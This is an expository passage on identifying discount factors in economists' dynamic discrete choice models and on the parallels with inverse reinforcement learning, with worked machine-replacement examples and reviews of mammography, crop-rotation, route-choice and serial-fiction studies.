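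The usual alternative is to give the utility function a few parameters and estimate β along with them. The estimate then depends on the form of the function, as it did for the bus manager and the young men in the career study. It also depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that the data determine only a set of possible values for β unless the researcher assumes a particular distribution, even when the utility function is parametric. If the researcher assumes almost nothing about the distribution, that set is the whole range from 0 to 1.

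More convincing evidence comes from people who face the same payoff today but different futures.

### The same payoff now, different prospects

The replacement records in the previous section fitted a myopic machine owner and one with a β of 0.9 equally well. Suppose some of the owner's new machines come from a bad batch and wear out with probability 0.6 each period instead of 0.3. They work just as well until they wear out, the owner knows which ones they are, and every replacement comes from the ordinary batch. A myopic owner replaces 2% of new machines from either batch, while an owner with a β of 0.9 replaces a larger share of the bad ones.

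The assumption that the batch changes a machine's prospects but not its current utility is an exclusion restriction. Applied economists had long used such arguments informally before Abbring and Daljord worked out what they imply. With the utility of a reference action r set to zero, the log-odds of any other action a are

log[P(a | x) / P(r | x)] = u(a, x) + βM(x)

where M(x) = Σₓ′ [f(x′ | a, x) − f(x′ | r, x)] V(x′) is how much more the future is worth after a than after r. If a has the same utility in states x₁ and x₂, subtracting one equation from the other removes that utility:

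log[P(a | x₁) / P(r | x₁)] − log[P(a | x₂) / P(r | x₂)] = β[M(x₁) − M(x₂)]

The left side comes directly from the data. For any trial value of β, the researcher can compute V from the choice probabilities, so β is the only unknown on the right.

Suppose the owner replaces 5% of new machines from the bad batch. The log-odds of keeping are 3.89 for an ordinary new machine and 2.94 for a bad one, a difference of 0.95. As before, V(x) is a constant minus log P(replace | x). Without that constant, the expected value next period after keeping a machine is 0.7 × 3.91 + 0.3 × 1.61 = 3.22 for an ordinary one and 0.4 × 3.00 + 0.6 × 1.61 = 2.16 for a bad one, a difference of 1.06. β is the ratio of the two differences, 0.95/1.06, or 0.90.

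The answer depends entirely on the exclusion restriction. If machines from the bad batch gave 0.95 units less utility while new, a myopic owner would also replace 5% of them, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the owner's choices. The researcher has to defend the restriction with other knowledge about the machines.

But some choices would contradict the model. If the owner replaced 10% of the bad batch, the same calculation would give a β of 1.27, and if he replaced only 1%, it would give −1.70. Neither is a possible discount factor, so the researcher would have to reject the exclusion restriction or some other part of the model. Without the restriction, the model could fit either pattern.

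Abbring and Daljord describe a real example from American drug insurance. Finkelstein and colleagues studied patients who paid 25% of the cost of their prescriptions until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A myopic patient cuts back only after passing $2,510, while a forward-looking patient who is close to that limit late in the year cuts back earlier. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is worth the same to a patient whether she has spent, say, $1,500 or $2,400 so far that year.

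Abbring and Daljord also describe Rossi's study of a petrol loyalty scheme, in which customers bought more often as they approached a reward. If points don't affect the current payoff from buying petrol, the speed-up helps reveal β. Rust's bus data have no comparable variable. Mileage is the only state, so the researcher would have to assume that an engine costs the same to run at two known mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

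### When several discount factors fit

The machine example has only one solution because replacement erases the machine's history. In general, V changes with β in a more complicated way, so the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which both 0.34 and 0.95 solve it. The difference in prospects is about 0.12 when β is 0.34 and only about 0.04 when β is 0.95, so multiplying it by β gives about 0.04 in both cases. Yet a person with a β of 0.34 values a payoff five periods away at less than 1% of what it would be worth now, while a person with a β of 0.95 values it at 77%.

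Applied papers have often cited Magnac and Thesmar as proof that a single exclusion restriction identifies β. Their proof instead restricts the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes action a now and r next period, the other takes r in both periods, and both continue optimally after that. It is hard to think of a natural experiment that would keep this difference constant. Under the more intuitive restriction on current utility, Abbring and Daljord proved only that the values of β that solve the model are isolated points, with finitely many outside any small interval next to 1. Hao and colleagues later proved that the number of solutions is at most the number of states minus one.

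The bound is lower if the effects of today's choice disappear quickly. If taking the reference action ρ times in a row erases those effects, there are at most ρ solutions. There is only one when replacing a machine erases its history at once, or when leaving a market ends the problem for good. But choices can reveal β only if today's choice affects future payoffs. If a firm can enter and leave a market at no cost, it can maximise each year's profit separately, and its choices carry no information about β.

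A second exclusion restriction often removes the false solutions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 solve one equation and 0.07 and 0.90 solve the other, so only 0.90 solves both. They then changed the choice probabilities so slightly that they stayed the same to two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value solved both. With the cutoff they chose for illustration, the data are compatible with any β from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91. A researcher who reported only the best-fitting value might miss one of these ranges.

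### When the end is in sight

Time can provide the exclusion restriction if the problem has a last period. The agent has no future to consider in that period, so the log-odds of each action reveal its utility. If utility was the same one period earlier, any difference in choices between the two periods must come from the discounted value of future utility.

Suppose the patient machine owner knows when he will close his business. He replaces 20% of worn machines when the closure is far off, 7.4% in the next-to-last period and 3.0% in the last. A myopic owner would replace 20% throughout. The patient owner's log-odds of keeping a worn machine rise by 0.93 between the last two periods, from 2.53 to 3.46. At the start of the last period, having a new machine instead of a worn one is worth 1.03 to him. Dividing 0.93 by 1.03 gives a β of 0.90.

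Comparing the last two periods gives at most one solution for the discount factor, while comparing the last period with one k periods earlier can give up to k solutions.

The assumption that utility stays the same over time is much harder to defend for people than for machines. Keane and Wolpin's extended career model lets several rewards change with age, and if tastes may change too, researchers can no longer isolate the effect of a shorter future from a worker's choices near retirement. The data usually have to include the last period, but the men in that study were at most 26, and the model ran to age 65. Researchers don't need data from the last period if an action erases the effects of past choices, as replacing an engine does, because they can then compare any two neighbouring periods as the end approaches.

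### Mammograms and present bias

All of this assumes that people discount at a constant rate. But in experiments, many people choose the larger, later of two prizes when both are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close. Economists often model this by giving today and the periods after it the weights 1, bβ, bβ², bβ³ and so on, where the present-bias factor b lowers the value of everything after today. (Papers usually write β for the present-bias factor and δ for the ordinary discount factor.) A person is naive if she underestimates how present-biased she will be in future.

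Fang and Wang (2010) review several earlier estimates in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*. Fang and Silverman estimated b at 0.338 and β at 0.88 for single mothers deciding about work and welfare, so a payoff a year away counts for about 30% as much as one today. Paserman estimated that low-wage job seekers discounted the first year at about 149%, but found the results sensitive to the assumed distribution of wages. Fang and Wang wanted to depend less on such assumptions.

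Fang and Wang studied whether women had mammograms. Nearly 25% of women did not have them as often as advised. In the model, a mammogram lowers a woman's chance of dying within two years and may also improve her health if she survives. It also has an immediate downside, which Fang and Wang interpret as mostly psychological and physical. For their exclusion restriction, they use whether the woman's mother is still alive or died after the age of 70. This helps predict the woman's own health, but they assume it does not affect what she gains or loses today.

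In this working paper (the published version came out in 2015), the estimate of b is about 0.72, which means women value all future benefits 28% less than ordinary discounting would imply. Their estimated belief about their future b is about 0.99, so they expect to have almost no present bias next time. Such a woman can keep putting off a mammogram, each time believing that she will have one in two years.

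The exclusion restriction may not hold. A woman whose mother died young may find a mammogram more frightening, or may feel relieved to have had one, and either reaction would change the immediate utility of having it. The estimated discount factor would then reflect part of that reaction as well as how much she values the future.

Fang and Wang claimed that almost all data sets the model can generate identify b, β and the woman's belief about her future b, provided there are enough exclusion restrictions to give more equations than unknowns. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's proof does not establish this. The proof uses a theorem which implies that, for almost all conceivable data, a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution. Fang and Wang then added that the true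 parameters must be the one exception, since they generated the data. But every data set the model can generate lies in the negligible set that the theorem does not cover, so the system could have one solution or many.

Two small models both satisfy Fang and Wang's definition of identification, but the data reveal the unknowns in only one of them. In the first, the data are two numbers that both equal an unknown a, so either number reveals a. In the second, the data are three numbers that all equal a₁ + a₂. This model also has more equations than unknowns, but the data can never separate a₁ from a₂. Abbring and Daljord called the proposition "void" and pointed out that the proof does not establish a condition the theorem requires.

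Abbring and Daljord thank Fang for his comments, but there seems to be no published reply to their objection, which leaves open whether the mammography model is identified. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), they and Fedor Iskhakov give conditions under which exclusion restrictions do identify present bias, and write that Fang and Wang's model is "possibly" identified too. But their main model assumes that people correctly foresee their own present bias, so the mammography study's finding of naivety has less theoretical support than its finding of present bias.

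Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, have since covered naive people as well, in problems with a last period and an action that ends them early. They assume utility stays the same over time but don't need to normalise the utility of any action.

### Corn, soybeans and the shape of utility

A researcher who can't find two states with exactly equal utility may still know something about the shape of the utility function, such as that a firm's profit should not fall when demand rises. Hao and colleagues use such restrictions to narrow down the discount factor β. For each trial β, the researcher computes the utilities that fit the choices perfectly and checks whether they satisfy the restrictions. The values of β for which they do form the identified set.

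Equality restrictions, such as that doubling all prices doubles profit or that a firm's entry cost doesn't depend on demand, are the most informative. They narrow β to a few possible values and often to one, sometimes even when the utilities remain unknown. Inequalities, such as that utility rises with some variable or rises at a decreasing rate, usually give a range. In a simulated market with a true β of 0.95, the inequalities together gave a range of 0.939 to 0.972. That calculation used the exact choice probabilities, so it leaves out sampling error.

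Inequalities can also fail to narrow the range of possible discount factors. In the machine example, it is reasonable to assume that a new machine yields more than a worn one, but the utilities satisfy this assumption at every β from 0 to 1.

Hao and colleagues applied the method to farms in Story County, Iowa, using satellite records of 583,390 small plots from 2012 to 2023. Each year a farmer plants corn or soybeans. Planting corn after corn brings in money now but depletes the soil, while soybeans add nitrogen that helps the next crop. Their model has three unobserved types of field. They assume that the payoff from planting corn after corn does not fall as market prices shift in favour of corn.

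For the third of fields where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, the identified set for β is 0.681 to 0.848 a year. Both bounds assume that the immediate payoff from corn doesn't fall when prices favour it more. The lower bound comes from the years when prices favoured corn most, when farmers planted corn after corn slightly less often than in middling years (41.6% against 43.1%). Myopic farmers would not do this under that assumption, so the farmers must have put some weight on the future loss from planting corn, which was larger in those years. The upper bound comes from comparing poor years for corn with middling ones. Farmers planted corn after corn more often in the middling years, when the future loss was smaller. If they were very patient, the smaller loss alone would have produced a bigger increase than the one observed, so the immediate payoff from corn would have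 to have fallen, contrary to the assumption.

These bounds are much less secure than they look from the sample of half a million plots. All the plots face the same prices each year, so the data contain only twelve years of variation in profitability. Hao and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities between good and bad years for corn from only 16 year-to-year changes, and smoothed those probabilities. Without the smoothing, the set becomes 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the original. Two other ways of sorting fields into types give sets that include 0. The published bounds also don't account for sampling error.

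For the half of fields where farmers almost always rotate crops, no β satisfies the restriction. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the restriction is wrong for those fields, and draw no conclusion about the farmers' patience.

### Following choices backwards through time

People's choices often change as a deadline approaches. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, Liu and Lin (2026) use these changes to identify the discount factor, even if the records stop before the deadline. They assume that utilities and transition probabilities stay the same throughout the records, but they assume nothing about the shape of utility or how much each state is worth after the records end.

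Their simplest example is a machine in good or worn condition that a firm can repair. The firm repairs good machines with probability 25.15%, 27.19% and 33.63% at three successive dates, and worn ones with probability 57.67%, 60.23% and 67.26%. The change in log-odds between two dates removes the current payoff, but leaves β multiplied by an unknown change in the value of a good machine relative to a worn one. A third date supplies a second such equation, and the Bellman equation links the two unknown changes. Eliminating them gives

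z₁ = β(dg + ρz₂)

Here z₁ is the log-odds of repairing a good machine at the first date minus the log-odds at the second, and z₂ is the log-odds at the second date minus the log-odds at the third. Repair changes the probability that a machine is worn next period by d = −0.20. Without repair, that probability is ρ = 0.50 higher for a worn machine than for a good one. To compute g, the researcher takes −log P(no repair) for a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one at the second date, then subtracts the corresponding difference at the third. With these data, z₁ is −0.106, z₂ is −0.305 and g is −0.102. The bracket is −0.132, so β is 0.80, the value that Liu and Lin used to generate the data.

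With more states, the method may need more dates. It also works only if choices change over time. If the repair rates were the same at every date, any β would fit. The method therefore could not identify β in Rust's model of Zurcher, where the chance of replacement depends only on mileage. If wages or repair prices drifted during the period, economists could mistake their effect for foresight.

Liu and Lin tested the method on simulated people who each make seven choices. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated β, whose true value is 0.80, in the most demanding of their three designs. They used two sets of choices, one of which contains ten times as much information about β per person as the other.

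| People | Less information: new method | Less information: maximum likelihood | More information: new method | More information: maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.282 | 0.149 |
| 100,000 | 0.364 | 0.260 | 0.136 | 0.121 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

A researcher who ignored the data and fixed β at 0.95 would be off by 0.15. When choices are less informative, estimating β with an error that small takes a million people, and the career study had 1,373 men. With 10,000 people making these less informative choices, the typical 95% confidence set covers the entire range searched, and with a million it is still 0.74 wide. These sets at least make it clear how little information the data contain about β.

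Allowing for present bias makes β even harder to estimate. Liu and Lin adapted a likelihood from Tsubota's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) and applied it to a million simulated people with a b of 0.70. The adapted likelihood reduced ordinary maximum likelihood's bias in β from 0.049 to 0.034, but its estimates varied so much more that the root mean squared error rose from 0.083 to 0.109.

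### Showing how much β matters

A researcher can check how much the data reveal about β by fixing it at each value on a grid, re-estimating all the other parameters, and plotting the highest log-likelihood reached. If the sample is large and the plot has a single clear peak, the values of β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 points of the maximum form a 95% confidence interval. By this standard, Stock and Wise's data on salesmen are as compatible with a β of .90 as with values close to their estimate of .78.

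If the curve is nearly flat or has two peaks, an ordinary standard error is misleading, and the researcher should report every range of β that fits. Drawing the curve for several forms of utility also helps. If a clear peak disappears under a more flexible form, as the evidence for Zurcher's patience did once the cost function was allowed to be nonlinear, the peak came from the original functional form.

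When an exclusion restriction is available, Abbring and Daljord suggest using it to estimate β first and then estimating the utilities with β fixed. The form of the utility function, which is often arbitrary, then does not affect the estimate of β. If several values of β remain possible, they recommend computing the utilities and the counterfactual for each.

The machine example shows what such a report might look like. Every row fits the original choices perfectly, with free replacement. The last two columns give the predicted percentage of worn machines replaced, first if new machines wear out with probability 0.6, and then if someone pays the owner 1 unit per replacement.

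| β | Faster wear | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 32 |

These forecasts are nearly the same whether β is 0.9 or 0.95, but they depend heavily on whether the owner is patient at all. Hao and colleagues point to two studies, by Fowlie and colleagues and by Igami, that re-estimated their models at several values of β around a baseline. Such a check needs to cover a wide enough range. Testing only values from 0.9 to 0.99 would leave out the entire identified set for the Iowa farmers.

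## What this means for inverse reinforcement learning

Economists who estimate dynamic choice models and machine-learning researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often fit the same equations to the same kind of data. An IRL researcher would call the machine owner's utilities his reward function, but would have the same difficulty as an economist in telling from his replacements whether he was patient.

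### The same formula from a different starting point

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL in 2010. The researcher lists features of each state and action, such as how many minutes a stretch of road takes. She then adds up how much of each feature a person accumulates over time, discounting later amounts by β, and looks for a decision rule that would produce the same totals on average. Many rules can do this, so the method picks the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy. In a single state, entropy is −Σₐ P(a | x) log P(a | x). It is zero if the person always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely.

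The solution attaches a weight to each feature, and the weighted sum of the features serves as the reward u(a, x). The decision rule then maximises expected discounted reward plus entropy. In each state, it sets the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ P(a | x) v(a, x) − Σₐ P(a | x) log P(a | x)

where v(a, x) is the payoff now plus β times the expected value of the next state. The best probabilities are exp{v(a, x)} / Σⱼ exp{v(j, x)}, and the highest value they can reach is log Σₐ exp{v(a, x)}. These are the logit formula and the V(x) of the economists' model.

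The worker for whom working is worth 0.8 more than retiring works with probability 69%. If retiring is worth 0, her choices are worth 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.55 on average. Their entropy is 0.62, and these add up to 1.17, which equals log(e^0.8 + 1). In the economists' model, the 0.62 is the average shock to the action she picks, which is positive because she sees the shocks before choosing.

The two methods also share a likelihood. Rawat and Rust explain that matching the feature totals gives the weights that maximise the likelihood of the observed choices. This equivalence is exact if the log-likelihood multiplies the term for a choice made t periods into the record by βᵗ. Each term is log P(a | x) = v(a, x) − V(x), and v(a, x) contains β times the expected next V. With the βᵗ factors, the V terms therefore cancel on average from one period to the next, leaving the discounted rewards minus V for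 the starting state. Economists usually weight all periods equally, so the two estimates can differ in a finite sample, but they converge to the same weights if the model is right.

### What the randomness means

Economists assume that the worker's choices look random only because the researcher can't see the shocks. In maximum entropy IRL, she randomises, as if she valued unpredictability for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would do this. They mention a derivation of the logit formula from the cost of acquiring information, but it covers only one-off choices. Bayesian IRL, an earlier method, treats the randomness as error. It uses the logit formula but computes the value of each choice as if the worker would make no errors in future.

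Choice data alone may not show whether people who depart from a model's predictions made a mistake or wanted something the model leaves out, but the difference matters when someone builds a product on the estimates. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, estimated drivers' rewards from their trips and used them to recommend the route with the highest reward. That recommendation would help drivers who had taken another route by mistake, but not those who had wanted to buy petrol on the way.

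Economists mostly estimate rewards to forecast behaviour under a new policy, while IRL researchers mostly want to automate a task people do, such as driving, without writing down a reward by hand. An IRL researcher can therefore be satisfied with a good imitation, and IRL papers report how closely the learned behaviour matches what people did.

### How IRL papers report fit

Barnes and colleagues used two weeks of trips, estimating the model on 110 million routes and testing it on 10 million from other days. Their main measure is the share of test trips where the recommended route exactly matches the driver's. The fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The IRL model matched 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%.

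In a comparison of methods in nine metropolitan areas, the form of the reward affected accuracy much more than the choice of IRL algorithm. The three best algorithms matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips with the most flexible reward, but the best of them matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward.

The ranking also depends on the measure of fit. Giving every link in the road network its own reward parameter raised the linear model's match rate from 45.5% to 49.3%, but it also raised the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, from 3.9 to 26.7. The model with more parameters predicted the right route more often, but assigned extremely low probabilities to some routes that drivers took.

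In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled the individual behaviour of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They used adversarial IRL, which trains a neural network to distinguish people's actions from a model's, and trains the model to produce actions that the network classifies as human. The reward comes from the network. Their version combines several decision rules with different planning depths, weighted according to the situation.

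The table gives results for held-out road layouts and traffic scenarios. Accuracy is the percentage of people's actions that matched the model's most likely action. Behaviour cloning is a neural network that predicts actions directly from the situation, without a reward.

| Model | Pedestrians: accuracy | Pedestrians: negative log-likelihood | Drivers: accuracy | Drivers: negative log-likelihood |
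|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 0.95 | 79.4 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial IRL with varying depth | 64.7 | 1.58 | 71.8 | 1.51 |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9 | 15.67 | 62.9 | 4.42 |

The new method clearly improves on standard adversarial IRL, but behaviour cloning fits better than the new method on both tasks. On the highway, even much cruder forecasts fit better. Drivers left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out time steps, so always predicting "idle" would be more accurate than the new method, which was right 71.8% of the time. A forecast that ignored the traffic and used each of the five actions' overall frequency as its probability would have a negative log-likelihood of about 0.80, roughly half the new method's.

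The reward-based model reproduces how a drive ends better than behaviour cloning does. When the models drove by themselves, the reward-based model's rate of overtaking every car differed from each participant's by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for behaviour cloning. Accuracy on single actions doesn't measure how small errors can add up over a drive.

An economist would look for a few other checks. The next table shows which of them appear in the two studies' main results.

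| Check | Barnes and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible benchmark without a reward, close to a saturated model | No | Yes, behaviour cloning |
| Myopic rival | No | No |
| Several discount factors | No, future rewards count in full | No, fixed at 0.99 per step |
| Changed conditions | Rewards from one region tried in another | New layouts and traffic, same rules |

A fully myopic driver would be a poor baseline in the route study, since he would have no reason to head for his destination. Both studies varied how far ahead people plan, but this does not test patience. The route model considers many routes for the first few steps and then assumes the best route to the destination, so it always accounts for the whole trip. Barnes and colleagues got the best results with ten of these initial steps.

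In the pedestrian and highway study, each decision rule adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps (its depth) and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. An appendix shows that if the estimates were exact, the average training signal would be the same at every depth. Differences between the rules therefore depend partly on errors in the estimates, which makes it hard to know how much the inferred depth reflects a person's foresight.

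Neither study tests whether its best model is compatible with the data. Both only rank models, and one model will rank first even if they all fit badly. Ranking is therefore a weaker check than the test that rejected neither the patient nor the myopic model of Harold Zurcher. The highway results show why it helps to include a flexible model and a forecast from overall frequencies in the ranking.

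### More trips on the same roads

Held-out data from the same environment can't be used to distinguish between observationally equivalent rewards. In route choice, for example, suppose drivers gained a small reward for every metre they climbed and lost the same amount for every metre they descended. Over a whole trip, the total would depend only on the difference in altitude between the start and the destination, which is the same for every route. These drivers would choose the same routes between any two places as drivers who didn't care about altitude, so neither the 110 million trips nor the 10 million test trips could be used to distinguish the two groups.

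This ambiguity is harmless if the model only recommends routes, even when a road closes, because the altitude terms still cancel on every remaining route. But a planner who used the same rewards to predict where people would shop might wrongly conclude that they prefer shops on hilltops.

Applying rewards learned in one region to another is a harder test, and Barnes and colleagues found that performance dropped. They take this as a sign that drivers' preferences differ between regions. As with Texas in the welfare study, there is another possible explanation. The rewards may partly reflect peculiarities of the local roads or maps, and the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

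Agreement between methods is also limited evidence. Kim and colleagues report that the rewards from their method and from standard adversarial IRL correlate at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This suggests the estimates are fairly stable, but both methods learned from the same choices in much the same way, so they could share an error. The paper treats the reward as a description of each participant within one environment and does not claim that it would carry over to another.

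### Discounting by the step

IRL researchers often choose the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, and van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known. The choice affects the estimated reward. In the machine example, raising β from 0 to 0.9 cut the estimated cost of having a worn machine by more than half.

A discount factor per step can also distort the estimated reward when steps differ in length. In the pedestrian task, standing still for one step takes 0.1 seconds and moving takes 0.4. At 0.99 per step, a pedestrian who waits for a second discounts everything afterwards by about 10%, while one who walks for a second discounts it by only 2.5%. If people don't discount the future more when they wait, the estimated reward for waiting has to compensate.

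The highway game contains information about foresight that the model doesn't use. Fuel runs out after 60 seconds and a crash ends the drive, so a driver who crashes early loses far more future points than one who crashes when the fuel is nearly gone. A forward-looking driver who keeps track of the fuel should therefore take more risks towards the end, much as the machine owner replaces fewer machines before closing his business. But the 11 numbers the model takes as input cover only speeds, lanes and gaps between cars, so it has to predict the same behaviour whether 50 seconds of fuel remain or two.

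### Changing the incentives

The pedestrian data could be used for a test like the one with Texas, without a new experiment. Participants lose 100, 500 or 1,000 points for hitting a car, depending on the car's colour. A researcher could estimate the model on roads with the two smaller penalties and predict how people cross the roads with the largest. The reward would have to include the penalty in points for the model to extrapolate from 500 to 1,000. A stronger test would change the cars' speed or the time limit for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

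IRL researchers do change conditions when the learner is a simulated robot. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a four-legged robot called an ant. After the researchers disabled two legs, an ant trained by pure imitation failed completely, while one that retrained with a reward inferred by adversarial IRL learned to crawl. This is good evidence that a reward can be more useful than a copied decision rule. However, the method's guarantee holds only if the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Few economic decisions meet either condition, since the costs of a job or a bus engine depend on what the person chooses.

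### Two environments or two horizons

Rawat and Rust also report a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant.

In the machine example, suppose the researcher observes the patient owner when new machines wear out with probability 0.3, and again when the probability is 0.6. If β is known, many sets of utilities fit his choices at either wear rate alone, but the sets that fit at both differ only by a constant added to all four utilities, which never affects what he does. So the researcher doesn't have to assume that replacement is free.

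The same observations identify β. When the wear rate rises, the owner cuts his replacement of worn machines from 20% to 11%, so his log-odds of keeping one rise by 0.72. The advantage of having a new machine instead of a worn one falls by 0.80. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives his β, 0.90. This works because the wear rate changes his prospects but not his utilities, as an exclusion restriction requires.

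The environments have to differ enough to produce a detectable difference in behavior. If the second wear rate were 0.31, the owner would replace 19.5% of worn machines instead of 20%. The researcher would need about 46,000 decisions about worn machines at each rate for that difference to reach two standard errors. Rawat and Rust write that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour made the general point in 2024 that, with limited data, the error in the reward depends on how different the environments are.

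People who differ in patience are another possible source of evidence. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues shows that both the reward and the discount factors can be identified by observing experts with different planning horizons. The result requires the experts to share the same reward, which is a strong assumption for people. In the career model, the types of men who stay in school longer may simply like school more.

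Observing agents who share a reward but have different horizons doesn't always identify the reward. Suppose two machine owners have the same utilities but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The first replaces 20% of worn machines and the second about 6%. Owners with discount factors of 0.70 and 0.20 would make exactly the same choices if keeping a worn machine were worth 3.00 instead of 3.46, and keeping a new one 4.38 instead of 4.51. Adding owners with other discount factors would not help, because a similar adjustment would fit them all. Any result that different horizons identify the reward must therefore depend on further conditions, such as a richer set of states and actions than in this example.

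### Readers of serial fiction

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) combines adversarial IRL with the economists' approach to identification. It studies 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. At each episode, a reader can pay to continue, wait to continue, or give up on the series. The model uses neural networks to include the text of the chapters in the state, and it allows for unobserved types of readers. Two types, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, account for most of the reading and nearly all purchases.

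To identify the reward, they assume that leaving has a payoff of zero and that nothing of value follows it. According to the documentation of econirl, a software package that includes the method, the estimates would have the same ambiguity as other IRL rewards without these two assumptions. This is the economists' normalisation, and it is more plausible here than in many applications because leaving a story ends the decision problem. It could still fail, because a reader who stops at a cliffhanger may feel worse than one who stops at a natural break. The model's estimates of how much readers enjoy the episodes around the cliffhanger would then be wrong.

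The estimates imply that the platform could earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers don't give up before they reach the good ones. Rawat and Rust cite the study, alongside Todd and Wolpin's work on school grants, as a case where a model estimated on a control group accurately predicted a treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment. Most IRL papers lack this kind of test. But Rawat and Rust give no figures for the predicted and actual effects, and the study's abstract doesn't mention an experiment. Without those figures, we can't tell whether a simpler model would have predicted the response equally well.

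A separate study by Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir suggests another possible test. They used a natural experiment on an American fiction platform, which shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series with more than a million users. Moderate cuts could increase revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading. A model of readers should be able to predict this pattern. How payments respond to the length of the wait also gives some evidence of how readers discount the future, because paying gets them the same episode sooner.

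### When prediction is enough

Many IRL researchers don't need the true reward. If a system will imitate people in the environment where it observed them, any reward that reproduces their choices is good enough. This covers a large share of what IRL is used for. Google Maps, for example, needs routes that drivers will like on today's roads. Its reward is mainly a compact way to store decisions, because a table of rewards needs one entry for each turn, while a table of decisions needs one for each combination of turn and destination.

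If only prediction matters, a researcher should compare the IRL model with one that has no reward. The simpler model may predict better, as behaviour cloning did on single actions in the road-crossing and highway tasks. The predictions also depend on the environment staying the same, which is hard to guarantee once people use the system. If enough drivers follow the same recommendation, the recommended road fills up. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learned its reward in a city. If the reward mixed up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, the car could perform well there and fail on country roads.

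Neural networks make this kind of confusion harder to avoid. A bus-engine model with linear costs could at least fail a fit test. A large network can approximate any reward function, including all those that fit the choices equally well. Which of these it learns depends on its starting values and on penalties that favour simple rewards, neither of which has much to do with what people want. Kim and colleagues removed a separate term from their model that would have represented this ambiguity explicitly, but their reward network can absorb the same term because it takes both the state and the action as inputs.

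A simpler reward gives biased estimates if its form is wrong, so it isn't automatically safer than a flexible one. van der Laan and colleagues note that flexible IRL methods generally don't provide valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, and they develop a method that does. Its intervals account for sampling error, but not for a wrong β or, where it matters, a wrong normalisation.

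The Google Maps study includes an example of a flexible reward compensating for an error in the map data. In Nottingham, the map marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave that stretch a large bonus to offset the penalty for private roads. The bonus improved the recommendations, but drivers had no special preference for that stretch. If someone corrected the map, the penalty would disappear but the bonus would remain, so the model would send too many drivers that way until it was retrained.
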